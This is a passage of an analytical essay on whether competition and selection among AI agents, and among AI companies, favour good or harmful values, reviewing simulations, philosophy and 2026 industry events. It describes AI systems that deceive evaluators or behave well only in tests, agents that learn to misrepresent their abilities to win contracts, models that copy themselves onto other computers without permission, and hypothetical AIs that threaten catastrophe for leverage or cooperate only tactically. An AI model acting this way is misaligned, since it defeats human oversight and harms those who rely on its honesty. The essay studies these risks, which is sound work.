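*AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, argues that even breeding AI could go wrong. Unless people control copying perfectly, breeding favours whatever escapes their control, much as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria. Farmers could breed cows for milk without making them harder to control, but developers select AI for intelligence, which may make it better at deceiving people. An AI would not have to be very intelligent to be dangerous,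 since even the rabies virus manipulates its hosts.

In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich reply to Hendrycks that Lewontin's conditions leave out who controls reproduction. Dogs meet all three conditions, yet people have bred many of them to be gentle and obedient, and have often killed the aggressive ones. By this standard AI is still domesticated, because people decide which systems to develop and release. It would "go feral" if it began to copy itself without supervision, and Boudry and Friederich agree that Hendrycks would then have good reason to worry.

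This is a good reply to the claim that selection by itself produces selfishness. It is less reassuring about safety, as Boudry and Friederich acknowledge. An army could breed AI to kill, just as some people have bred dogs to fight, and the AI would still be domesticated.

A clever AI might also work out what its developers were selecting for and hide its selfishness. Boudry and Friederich object that this argument assumes the selfishness it is meant to explain. They are right about deliberate scheming, but developers who select whatever looks cooperative in tests may end up with some systems that behave well only in tests, even if none began with a selfish aim. Boudry and Friederich add that a Darwinian explanation would require selfishness to build up over many generations without developers stopping it, and they know of no compelling reason to expect that.

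Boudry made a shorter version of the case in a PNAS commentary in July 2026. He agreed that uncontrolled evolution would be dangerous but thought Müller, Steels and Szathmáry had overstated how close it is. In their *Reply to Boudry* (2026), they answered that developers can judge complex systems only by their behaviour, so tests may miss rare but catastrophic failures. They also cited experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit prompting, or exploited weaknesses in other computers to copy themselves without permission. Because so much is at stake, they want regulators to act before the danger is certain.

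Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, responds that dog breeders also judged dogs by their behaviour, without knowing any genetics. He adds that precaution can do harm, as when opposition to nuclear power led to more deaths from air pollution. But a breeder who misjudges a dog endangers few people, so the comparison does little to answer the worry about catastrophic failures.

The self-copying experiments weaken the claim that people fully control AI's reproduction. Müller and colleagues accept that the experiments do not yet show evolution, which would also require the copies to differ in ways that affect how well they spread. The two sides are closer on policy than their exchange suggests, since Boudry supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents.

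Charles Darwin described an intermediate case, in which breeders change a breed unconsciously by favouring certain animals, without aiming at a particular trait. A company that controlled every copy of its agents could still breed them unconsciously if it chose among them only by how much money each one made.

### A market of twenty agents

Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) created such a situation in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*. In each of 25 rounds, they gave 20 agents the same arithmetic problem, such as multiplying two pairs of five-digit numbers and subtracting one product from the other. Every agent used Claude Sonnet 4.6. The agents differed only in their system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each task.

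Each agent began with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for any answer, right or wrong. In one market, agents were fined 500 for a wrong answer. In the other, there was no fine, but agents paid one unit for every token (a word or part of a word) they wrote. To replace a bankrupt agent, the researchers picked one of the five most profitable survivors at random and had Claude rewrite its prompt "with variation" for the new agent. Neither the agents nor the model that rewrote the prompts knew the payment rules, and the agents had no memory or feedback, so they could not plan how to survive.

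The researchers ran each market ten times. Average accuracy rose from 37% to 94% when mistakes brought fines. When agents paid for tokens, average output fell from 309 tokens to 160, and accuracy fell from 37% to 10%.

The payment rules put agents in both markets under selection pressure. In the market with fines, an agent had to be right 80% of the time to break even. The average agent lost about 215 units a round at the initial accuracy but gained about 70 a round by the end. In the other market, the average agent lost 209 units a round at first and still lost 60 at the end, because it wrote more than the 100 tokens its fee covered. Selection there had probably not finished when the experiment stopped.

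Rewriting might have changed the prompts in a particular direction even without selection. To check this, Pilgrim and colleagues ran a control in which they removed two agents at random each round and rewrote the prompts of randomly chosen parents. Accuracy rose from 38% to 67%. With only ten runs, this rise was not statistically significant after correction for twelve comparisons (p = 0.117), though it was before correction (p = 0.039). Claude may well tend to write prompts that encourage fuller working, so selection may not explain the whole rise from 37% to 94%. But the final accuracy in both markets differed significantly from the control's 67%.

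The Price equation, which Henrich uses for human groups, helps to separate the two effects. Let x be an agent's accuracy and w the number of agents it leaves in the next round, including itself if it survives. Since the population stays at 20, the average of w is 1, and

Δx̄ = Cov(w, x) + E(wΔx)

The covariance measures selection, and the last term measures how rewriting changes accuracy. In the control, agents die and reproduce at random, so the covariance is zero on average and any consistent trend comes from rewriting.

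### Correlated traits

Agents in the second market became much less accurate, even though nobody paid for wrong answers. The reason is that accuracy and output length are correlated traits, meaning that they tend to change together because they have a common cause. Language models do arithmetic better when they write out the steps, which takes more tokens. The correlation between accuracy and tokens used was 0.82 across the 1,751 agents in the experiment and 0.78 in the control, so selection did not create it.

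Suppose an agent's expected number of descendants depends only on the number of tokens it uses, t, and falls by a small amount s for each extra token. Then

w = 1 − s(t − t̄), so Cov(w, x) = −s Cov(t, x)

If longer answers are usually more accurate, Cov(t, x) is positive and selection lowers accuracy, even though w does not depend on accuracy.

One surviving prompt told the agent it was "a silent calculator", and another told it to write nothing. In eight of the ten runs of this market, all the final agents descended from a single founder. Surviving prompts in the other market told agents to work step by step and check their calculations.

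Other traits of language models may be linked in less obvious ways. Pilgrim and colleagues mention research in which models trained to write insecure code also behaved badly in unrelated conversations. A company that selects agents for one trait may therefore change others that it does not measure.

Human values could spread in the same way. A value might become common because it tends to accompany something that helps a group, even if the value is useless or costly. Opposition to slavery may have been such a value for British Dissenters. In such cases, the success of the people who hold a value is weak evidence that it is useful, and weaker evidence that it is correct.

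Boudry and Friederich could reply that no real company would keep a calculator that is wrong nine times out of ten. That is true of arithmetic, which anyone can check, but less true of legal research or medical summaries, where a customer may not find the mistake for months, if ever. Most businesses also pay for the tokens their agents use, so they have a reason to prefer agents that give short answers.

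### Cooperation among agents that copy success

Experiments on cooperation are closer to the question of which values win than those on accuracy, because accuracy is not a moral value. Aron Vallinder and Edward Hughes ran an early one in 2024, using models that are now several generations old. Their agents played a donor game, in which one player can give up resources so that another gains more than the first gave up. After each of ten generations, the top half of the agents survived and advised new agents, who then devised their own strategies. Pilgrim and colleagues report that cooperation rose among agents built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, fell among those built on GPT-4o, and did not reliably rise among those built on Gemini 1.5.

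The same rule for choosing survivors thus had opposite effects on different models. One reason may be that selection can only act on the strategies a model produces. But there was no control run without selection, so some of the change may have come from how the models wrote new strategies.

Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, studied a much larger population. They asked three small models, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini, to write strategies for three games. In half the prompts they requested a collective attitude, using words such as "altruistic", and in the other half a selfish one. The models then turned each strategy into code, which let the researchers simulate 512 users with an agent each.

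In one game, players either kept a unit of money or put it into a common fund, which was doubled and shared equally. In another, a disaster occurred unless at least half the players contributed to preventing it. In the third, players harvested a resource that could run out. After playing, each user compared results with another user chosen at random, and was more likely to copy that user's model and attitude if that user had done better. This is payoff-biased imitation, one of the ways norms are thought to spread between human groups. Each run lasted 2,000 generations, and each version was run 100 times.

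The results depended heavily on how many agents played together. The table gives averages for the last 100 generations. Welfare is the players' total reward, scaled so that 0% is the worst possible total and 100% the best.

| Game | Collective agents, groups of 4 | Collective agents, groups of 64 | Welfare, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common fund | 40% | 11% | 65% | 4% |
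| Preventing a disaster | 18% | 9% | 57% | 23% |
| Shared resource | 56% | 19% | 91% | 15% |

Willis and colleagues think selection between groups probably helped cooperation in the small groups. If half the population is collective, about one in sixteen random groups of four consists entirely of collective agents, and such groups can do very well. A random group of 64 almost never consists entirely of collective agents.

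However, individual incentives also change with group size. A player who puts one unit into the common fund gets half of it back in a group of four, but only about 3% in a group of 64. Contributors therefore lose more in large groups, and cooperation might collapse there even without selection between groups.

The simulation also leaves out most of what keeps people honest. The players were anonymous, so they could not build a reputation, and they could not talk to or punish one another. Real users might also stay with a familiar product even if a rival earned more. The results are fairly strong evidence that copying high earners can spread selfish strategies when nothing else restrains them, but they do not show how well ordinary institutions would restrain such strategies.

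In *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation*, Gupta, Zhong and colleagues (2026) tested one such institution. Their agents fished from a shared lake without knowing exactly how their catches would affect future fish stocks. They could punish one another, learn how successful others had been, and vote each round on a common rule. A run ended when the fish ran out, an agent starved, or 50 rounds had passed.

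The researchers removed voting and information about others' success, separately and together, to see which mattered. Societies with neither lasted about 16 rounds on average, those with only the information lasted 18, and those with only voting lasted 27. Voting helped most in societies whose agents started with selfish instructions, which lasted 38 rounds. The researchers suspect that agents who could see others' results were tempted to imitate short-term winners. Fishermen in Alanya likewise protected their stocks by agreeing on rules rather than copying whoever caught the most.

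The effect varied between models, though. With voting alone, societies of GPT-4o agents lasted 17 rounds, about half as long as the others. Each condition had only ten runs, so the exact figures could easily change.

### Agents that learn how to win

Agents can also change by learning, without any of them dying out. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026) calls selection among existing versions Darwinian and the inheritance of learned improvements Lamarckian, after Jean-Baptiste Lamarck, a biologist who thought animals passed on traits they acquired during their lives. Learning can be much faster than selection because an agent does not have to wait for a useful variation to arise by chance.

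Batu El and James Zou studied learning under competition in *Moloch's Bargain* (2025). They fine-tuned models (trained existing models further) to win an audience's approval. Pilgrim and colleagues report that the models also became more likely to behave harmfully. This resembles the collapse of accuracy in the token market, since training for one result changed something else. But the link may be more direct here, because a false claim can itself win over an audience, whereas a wrong sum did not help an agent survive.

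In *Evolving Deception* (2026), Zonghao Ying and colleagues let agents bid for contracts, reflect on the results and rewrite their own instructions. The agents came to misrepresent their abilities and won more contracts by doing so. These agents improved individually, so the experiment does not show selection across a population.

Boudry argues that a deceptive language model, unlike a moth with misleading wing markings, has no stake in whether its deception works, because its spread does not depend on it. That may be true of a chatbot whose developer ignores whether its deception succeeds. But if businesses copied the instructions of whichever agents won the most contracts, deception that helped an agent win contracts would also help its instructions spread. As with the moth, this could happen without any intention to deceive.

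Honesty could also succeed if customers checked bidders' claims and refused to hire agents that had lied. As with merchants and clerks, its success depends on how easily other people can detect cheating and go elsewhere.

### Selection between groups of people who use AI

Selection can also act on how people use AI. In *Group Selection as a Safeguard Against AI Substitution*, Zhong, Eisenmann and colleagues (2026) compare people who use AI as a substitute, letting it do most of a creative task, with people who use it as a complement, asking it for suggestions but doing the work themselves.

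They build on a model by Henrich in which people learn a skill from the most skilled person they can find. Most learners end up worse than their teacher, but a few do better, and the next generation learns from them. If the teacher's skill is z, a learner's skill is a random draw from

Gumbel(z − α, β)

a bell-like distribution with a longer tail at the top. Here α is how far a typical learner falls short of the teacher, and β is how much learners vary. The average learner reaches z − α + 0.58β, while the best of N learners can expect to reach about z − α + β(ln N + 0.58).

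Zhong and colleagues assume that AI reduces both α and β, and that it reduces them more when people use it as a substitute than as a complement. In one of their examples, complementary use lowers α by 20% and β by 5%, while substitution halves both. If α is 10 and β is 2 without AI, and 1,000 people learn from the same teacher, the average person ends up 8.8 points below the teacher and the best learner 5.0 points above. With AI as a complement, the average person ends up 6.9 points below and the best learner 6.2 above. With AI as a substitute, the average person ends up 4.4 points below and the best learner 2.5 above. Substitution therefore helps the average person most in the short run, but it slows the progress that later generations depend on.

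When everyone can learn from everyone else, people copy those who use AI as a substitute because they are doing better, so substitution takes over. The researchers then divided 1,000 simulated people into three groups. In one run, people had an 85% chance of choosing whom to copy from their own group, and otherwise chose from the whole population. A group whose members used AI as a complement had time to pull ahead, and the other groups eventually copied it. In a broader set of runs, complementary use won only when the chance of choosing from one's own group was above about 90%.

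Such strong boundaries may be hard to maintain when people can watch strangers use AI online. They would also slow the spread of good practices, because people would learn less from other groups.

Experiments give some support to the assumption that AI makes human work less varied, but nobody has measured the effect over generations. Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that their model lacks strong quantitative validation, and that newer AI systems might remove the limit on variety. If AI discovered better methods, progress would no longer depend only on the best human learner. The model is therefore a reason to watch for a conflict between individual and group success, but weak evidence that one will occur.

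### From simulations to deployed agents

These experiments use populations small enough for researchers to observe every agent and change one rule at a time, which makes them good for showing that a mechanism can work. Pilgrim and colleagues showed that a payment rule can change agents' behaviour even when no agent knows about the rule. But researchers can't use a simulation with a fixed task and automatic copying to estimate how often this happens in real businesses, where engineers deliberately redesign agents and customers complain.

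The difference could make real agents better or worse than simulated ones. A company that noticed falling accuracy could start to penalise mistakes. But real agents do many more kinds of work, and a company may not measure the traits that matter most, so a harmful change could continue for much longer than 25 rounds.

The choice of model also matters. Models differed greatly in the cooperation experiments, and Pilgrim and colleagues used only one. If most businesses build their agents on the same few models, the developers of those models may influence agents' values more than competition between the agents does. But competition could also favour particular models, as it did when simulated users copied the model and attitude of those who earned more.

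To find out whether deployed agents are evolving, researchers would need records of which agents businesses copy, what they change in the copies, and which versions they drop. They would also need a control like Pilgrim and colleagues', since agents may change only because a model keeps rewriting their instructions. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, argue that regulators need measurable thresholds to decide when an AI deployment has become evolvable enough to require controls on copying. They want the assessment to cover the whole system an agent works in, because a company can test a model thoroughly before release and still select for bad behaviour afterwards.

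## Would good values still win among AI agents and the institutions that run them?

Competition could act on AI much faster than it has acted on human groups, because software takes minutes to copy while a clan takes generations to grow. *The Future of Human Evolution* (Bostrom, 2004) describes two ways competition might remove what people value. In the first, minds that run on computers pay specialised programs to do more and more of their thinking, and minds that insist on doing everything themselves fall behind. The result could be a rich, clever economy with no conscious beings in it. In the second, the workers are conscious but do only drab, repetitive work, because those who stop to joke or dance earn less. Bostrom did not predict either outcome, but he argued that a good outcome so far is little reason to rule them out.

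The blog post *Meditations on Moloch* (Alexander, 2014) describes a more general trap, in which people competing for one thing can get ahead by giving up something else they value. Those who refuse fall behind, so eventually everyone gives it up and nobody has gained an advantage.

### Whether past moral progress will continue

Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill argue in Forethought's essay on moral convergence that past moral progress is weak evidence about the future. Liberal values may have spread in a single wave that could have gone another way. If China had industrialised first, modern values might be less individualistic, and if Germany had won the Second World War, they might be much more authoritarian. Liberal values may instead have spread because they suited industrial economies, which needed the work of ordinary people. Or countries may have conformed to one another to make trade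 easier and war less likely. None of these explanations gives much reason to expect further progress once AI does most of the work.

Accident probably doesn't fully explain the spread of liberal values, because opinion has moved in much the same direction in societies with very different histories. The economic explanation is harder to dismiss. It is also more worrying, because it implies that liberal values will lose an important support when human labour loses its economic value. They would probably not disappear at once, since norms often outlast their usefulness.

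Past reforms also relied on people who could protest, strike or sue. Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that developers could design digital minds that never complain and even enjoy their servitude, and that this might still be wrong. Railton's mechanism depends on neglected groups pushing back, so it would not help these minds.

Huemer could reply that progress comes from better reasoning, and that AI may reason about ethics better than any human. Moorhouse and MacAskill think it probably will. But they expect many people to ignore conclusions they dislike, or to choose AI advisers that share their outlook, as politicians do with human advisers.

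If wealth and safety make people more liberal, the abundance that AI could bring should help liberal values spread. Moorhouse and MacAskill consider a related argument, that very rich people run out of things to buy for themselves and spend the rest on others. But so far, billionaires give away only about $50 billion a year, or 6% of the $800 billion that their roughly $16 trillion would earn at a 5% return. This suggests that abundance alone would not make people generous, though it does not refute Inglehart, whose theory is about security in childhood rather than spare money in adulthood.

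Patience might also help good values spread. People who care about future generations have a reason to save more, so their share of the world's wealth should grow. But a patient fanatic gains in the same way, and people may make the most important decisions before anyone's savings have grown enough to matter.

When wealth grows faster, a group that reinvests more than others comes to dominate sooner. Suppose one group reinvests all its returns of 5% a year, while everyone else spends a fifth of theirs and so grows by 4%. If the group starts with 1% of all wealth, by a rough calculation it will own half after about 480 years. If AI raised returns to 50% a year, the group would need only about 67 years. Spending on leisure, art or the care of the weak is a disadvantage in this kind of competition, even though these are much of the reason people want wealth.

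### Races that everyone loses, and rivals who want to race

In a July 2025 talk, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith asked whether goodness can compete. He expects AI to outdo humans at nearly every kind of work eventually, but does not think this alone would defeat human values. Just as parents can hire a guard for their children without being good at fighting, people could decide what work is for while AIs do it. This assumes that developers can make AIs pursue the goals people give them, and Carlsmith asks what could still go wrong if they can.

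One danger is a race that leaves everyone worse off. Two countries may build huge arsenals because each fears the other, though both would prefer small ones and spend the savings on something else. Space settlers might burn most of their resources to reach distant galaxies first. Such races are hard to stop, but everyone in them has a reason to agree to slow down if they can trust one another to keep the agreement. Carlsmith is fairly optimistic that better technology will make these agreements easier.

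He thinks a harder problem arises if good values are themselves a disadvantage. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed the "strategy-stealing assumption" that people with good values can copy any strategy a rival uses to gain influence, then decide later how to use it. Suppose an AI with bad values controls 1% of the world's resources and humans control the rest. Humans could divide into 99 groups, each with the same resources as the AI and able to do whatever it does. By symmetry, each group should end up with as much influence as the AI, so humans would keep about 99% of the influence.

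Christiano regards this as a useful approximation but lists many ways it could fail. For example, an AI that starts with 1% of all resources might invest everything it has, while humans invest a tenth of theirs and live on the rest. Humans would then have 9.9 units invested for every unit of the AI's, so the AI could expect about 9% of the eventual influence instead of 1%. An AI might also threaten to destroy the world unless it gets half of everything, and people who want the world to survive cannot copy that threat. But Christiano adds that a large majority can simply stop a dangerous minority instead of copying it.

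Carlsmith uses the example of "locusts", agents that want only to grow and consume resources as fast as possible, to illustrate the problem. Suppose burning a galaxy would let a fleet reach the next one 1% faster. Someone who wants to fill the universe with happy people and an AI that wants to fill it with paperclips would both rather keep the galaxy, so they could agree not to burn it. A locust has no reason to agree, because it doesn't want the galaxy for anything else.

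Good values can also be a disadvantage in more ordinary ways. An honest agent gives up the gains from lying and stealing, and one that cares about suffering will avoid methods that cause it. Anyone who wants to protect humans has to protect bodies that a plague could kill. Agents that don't care what their successors value can skip careful checks when they copy and redesign themselves. Some ideas may also persuade people more easily than better ones do. Carlsmith also warns against taking comfort from the success of liberal democracies, because they have competed for only about a century and against only a few of the many possible political systems.

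Some of these differences favour good values. A reputation for honesty attracts partners, as it did for merchants, and a hostile AI would depend on power stations and computers that its enemies could attack. Nobody knows whether good or bad values would have the greater advantage among AIs. The locust example shows that good values could lose even if everyone who holds them is clever and well organised, but it doesn't show that this is likely.

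Optimists reply that locusts might not gain much in space, because burning more resources hardly speeds up a fleet that is already travelling close to the speed of light. Defenders may also have a large advantage over attackers, so a peaceful society could protect its own galaxies with a small share of its resources and use the rest as it liked. Carlsmith is surprised that people are so confident about this, since nobody has fought such a war. If attackers had the advantage, peaceful societies would have to keep arming themselves against rivals who enjoy building weapons.

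Even a perfect defence would solve only part of the problem. Bostrom distinguishes between dying out and surviving with an ever smaller share of the world's resources. A society could be safe behind its borders while locusts took everything that nobody yet owned. Carlsmith thinks such a future might not be worthless, because locusts would have to be intelligent enough to build spaceships and might therefore be conscious. But he thinks people should try to prevent it, because it could plausibly be very bad.

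### Whether competition could favour trust again

The AI researcher Beren Millidge is more hopeful about competition. In a talk in December 2025, he considered a future with many AIs, none strong enough to rule the others. He pointed out that plankton compete fiercely for the same sunlight in much the same water, yet no single kind has replaced the rest. When a species becomes very common, others gain more by exploiting its weaknesses, which biologists call frequency-dependent selection. Weaker AIs could join forces against one that tried to take over, much as Boehm's foragers did against bullies.

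Millidge thinks human kindness and loyalty arose from competition, because people who trust one another can defeat people who fight alone. AIs that trade and form alliances would have similar reasons to care about their reputations and punish cheats. They might cooperate better than humans. A pharaoh who sent an army abroad had to worry that the general would seize the throne, whereas an AI could send a copy of itself. AIs might also detect a planned betrayal by inspecting one another's workings. Millidge regards liberalism as a social technology that lets people with different beliefs work together, and he thinks AIs might invent something similar.

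This is a reasonable extension of cultural group selection, but it has the same limit, since cooperation that helps a group can leave outsiders unprotected. Critics of Millidge point out that humans cooperate with people of similar power but have treated other animals badly. They also compare AIs to corporations, which keep contracts and protect their reputations, but whose cooperation would benefit nobody in a world that contained only corporations.

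Another objection is that AIs might cooperate only as a tactic. People avoid stealing partly because they can't work out in each case whether a theft would benefit them, so they learn a general rule and come to care about it. Millidge concedes that AIs with much more computing power might not need such rules, because they could keep calculating when to betray their partners. Such AIs would be reliable only while honesty served them best, unlike the people in Williams's account who value truth for its own sake.

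Tactical cooperation is still useful. A merchant who is honest only because the courts work is an acceptable trading partner until they stop working. But humans who depended on AIs that cooperated only tactically would have to maintain effective courts, and enough power to make cheating unprofitable, for as long as they lived alongside those AIs.

The ease of copying AIs, which Millidge finds promising, also weakens his argument. An AI that acquires more computers can fill them with copies of itself, so it may need fewer allies than a human ruler does. If most AIs already cared about humans, they could band together against those that didn't, and Millidge recommends making as many caring AIs as possible. Such alliances could preserve concern for humans, but the people who trained the AIs would have to instill it first. The simulations in which selfish strategies spread because agents copied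 high earners are another reason not to rely on competition to produce that concern.

### AI companies under pressure in 2026

AI companies already have to decide how much they will sacrifice for their principles. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, promised in 2023 to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. The company dropped that promise in February 2026. Version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) explains that if one developer paused and others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, an executive said that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

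Competition was one reason for the change, but Anthropic (2026) also wrote that in some cases it had been unsure whether a model had passed a danger threshold, and that the strongest safeguards might be impossible without collective action. The company believes the old policy still did some good, because OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months. If so, the norm spread by imitation, but only in a form that its followers could sustain.

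Anthropic's new promises depend partly on its rivals. If it clearly leads the field, it promises to delay a highly capable model until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. If every competitor with such a model can make that case, it promises to delay until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs. It promises less in other situations, though it said in April that it was still free to pause whenever it thought it should.

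Conditional promises suit the kind of race that Carlsmith thinks agreements can stop, because a company risks little by promising to slow down if its rivals do. They work only if companies can check on one another. The timing of the change is less reassuring, because Anthropic wrote that the situation it feared had "not yet arisen" but seemed likely enough to prepare for. Bostrom had suggested that groups that expect to lose may cut back on values that put them at a disadvantage even before anyone overtakes them. Expecting competition can therefore be enough to weaken a commitment.

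Anthropic's later conduct was more mixed. In June it suggested a global pause but warned that rivals would race ahead if only one company stopped (The Straits Times, *Anthropic calls for global freeze in AI development*, 2026). In September the four biggest AI companies endorsed a slower pace even at a cost (Berkowitz, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, 2026). At the end of November, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported that Anthropic had stopped the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could keep up. A pause in releases does not by itself stop anyone from training stronger models, but it can reduce a company's sales, so it is still evidence that a company near the front of a race will sometimes accept a disadvantage that no law requires.

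In its dispute with the Pentagon, Anthropic faced pressure from a customer instead of a rival. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) recounts the history from the court's opinion. Anthropic's contracts prohibited using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and for mass surveillance of Americans. On 24 February, the day the new safety policy took effect, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth demanded that the company allow all lawful uses. Anthropic refused two days later. In early March, Hegseth declared Claude a supply-chain risk, and the Pentagon ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

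A federal appeals court upheld the decision in September over one judge's dissent, as Stanciuc reported in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic has asked the court to reconsider, arguing that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. In November, Morse wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that the full court would probably rehear the case.

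The dispute shows that a company with other customers can keep a costly restriction, but not that the restriction is right. One can reasonably think an elected government should decide how its armed forces use a lawful product. The dispute also shows how selection could work even if no company changes its mind. If the Pentagon replaces Anthropic with suppliers that accept all lawful uses, military AI will come from companies with fewer restrictions, whatever happens to Anthropic.

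### Which of the old conditions would still hold

In the past, treating people well tended to benefit a group when it needed skilled people to work willingly, when people could leave or fight back, and when trade was worth more than plunder. If reforms on behalf of outsiders required sacrifices, a country also had to be secure enough to bear them.

The need for willing human workers is the condition most likely to fail. A government whose farms, factories and offices run on AI would lose little if its citizens stopped working. Governments could make human labour valuable again only by banning the machines that replace it, but they could give everyone a share of what the machines produce. Bostrom similarly suggests that his imagined future could tax the most efficient kinds of mind and subsidise those that live in ways people value. Citizens would be wise to secure such arrangements while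 employers still need their work, because they will have less bargaining power afterwards.

AI agents do skilled work that is hard to check. Clerks and engineers once had some protection because they did such work, and employers had to treat them well to get it done well. But developers train agents to be willing, so doing this kind of work will give agents little protection if some of them turn out to have interests of their own. They would need people to protect them by law, as animals do.

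Businesses and customers may still be able to switch from one AI supplier to another. Switching would be easier if the law let them take their data and their agents' instructions with them, and if regulators kept a few companies from controlling the whole market. Citizens have a harder time leaving a country, and an agent can't leave its owner unless it escapes.

AI could also make resistance much less effective. Rulers have always depended on soldiers, police and officials, some of whom refused to carry out cruel orders. With automated weapons and surveillance, rulers would need far fewer people to cooperate, so Anthropic's two restrictions both bear on this condition. A company's contract is weak protection, because the government can find another supplier. A law requiring human officials to approve the use of force and courts to approve surveillance would bind every supplier. It would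 also address the objection that private companies should not decide such matters.

Trade stays more attractive than plunder only while each side can defend itself and has something to offer. Humans may have little to offer except what they own, so they would depend heavily on secure property rights. Bostrom doubts that those rights would always hold, since powerful agents could steal openly or persuade governments to change the law in their favour. Loyal AIs could guard people's property, and independent inspectors could check that those AIs are loyal. This would help keep cheating unprofitable for AIs that cooperate only as a tactic.

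The last condition is the freedom to make sacrifices for one's values without losing to a rival. Most AI companies lack this freedom, which Britain had after 1815. A law that requires the same sacrifices of every competitor can restore it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), proposes principles for AI legislation. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists them as required risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators who work inside the companies, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and a slower pace for the most advanced models. Anthropic's conditional commitments require companies to be able to verify one another's promises, which inspections would allow. Because Amodei heads a company that the proposals would affect, legislators have reason to examine whether they would also burden smaller rivals.

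National laws cannot stop competition between countries. Bostrom argues that if one country protects what it values in ways that slow its growth, others will eventually overtake it. He concludes that only a "singleton", a world order with a single decision-making power at the highest level, could control the process. This could be a world government, a stable alliance or even a shared moral code that enforces itself. He may be too pessimistic about partial measures, because some protections barely slow growth and a strong country can sustain others for a long time. But his argument is persuasive when rivals are similarly strong and a small advantage can give one of them a decisive lead.

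Carlsmith accepts that the best futures probably require limits on competition, but he fears what people might do to enforce them. A power strong enough to stop anyone from building locusts could also stop experiments and dissent. A treaty that banned a few dangerous kinds of agent, with inspectors from several countries, would need much less power than a world government. It would also leave people free to move between countries, whereas nobody could leave a world government that turned out badly.
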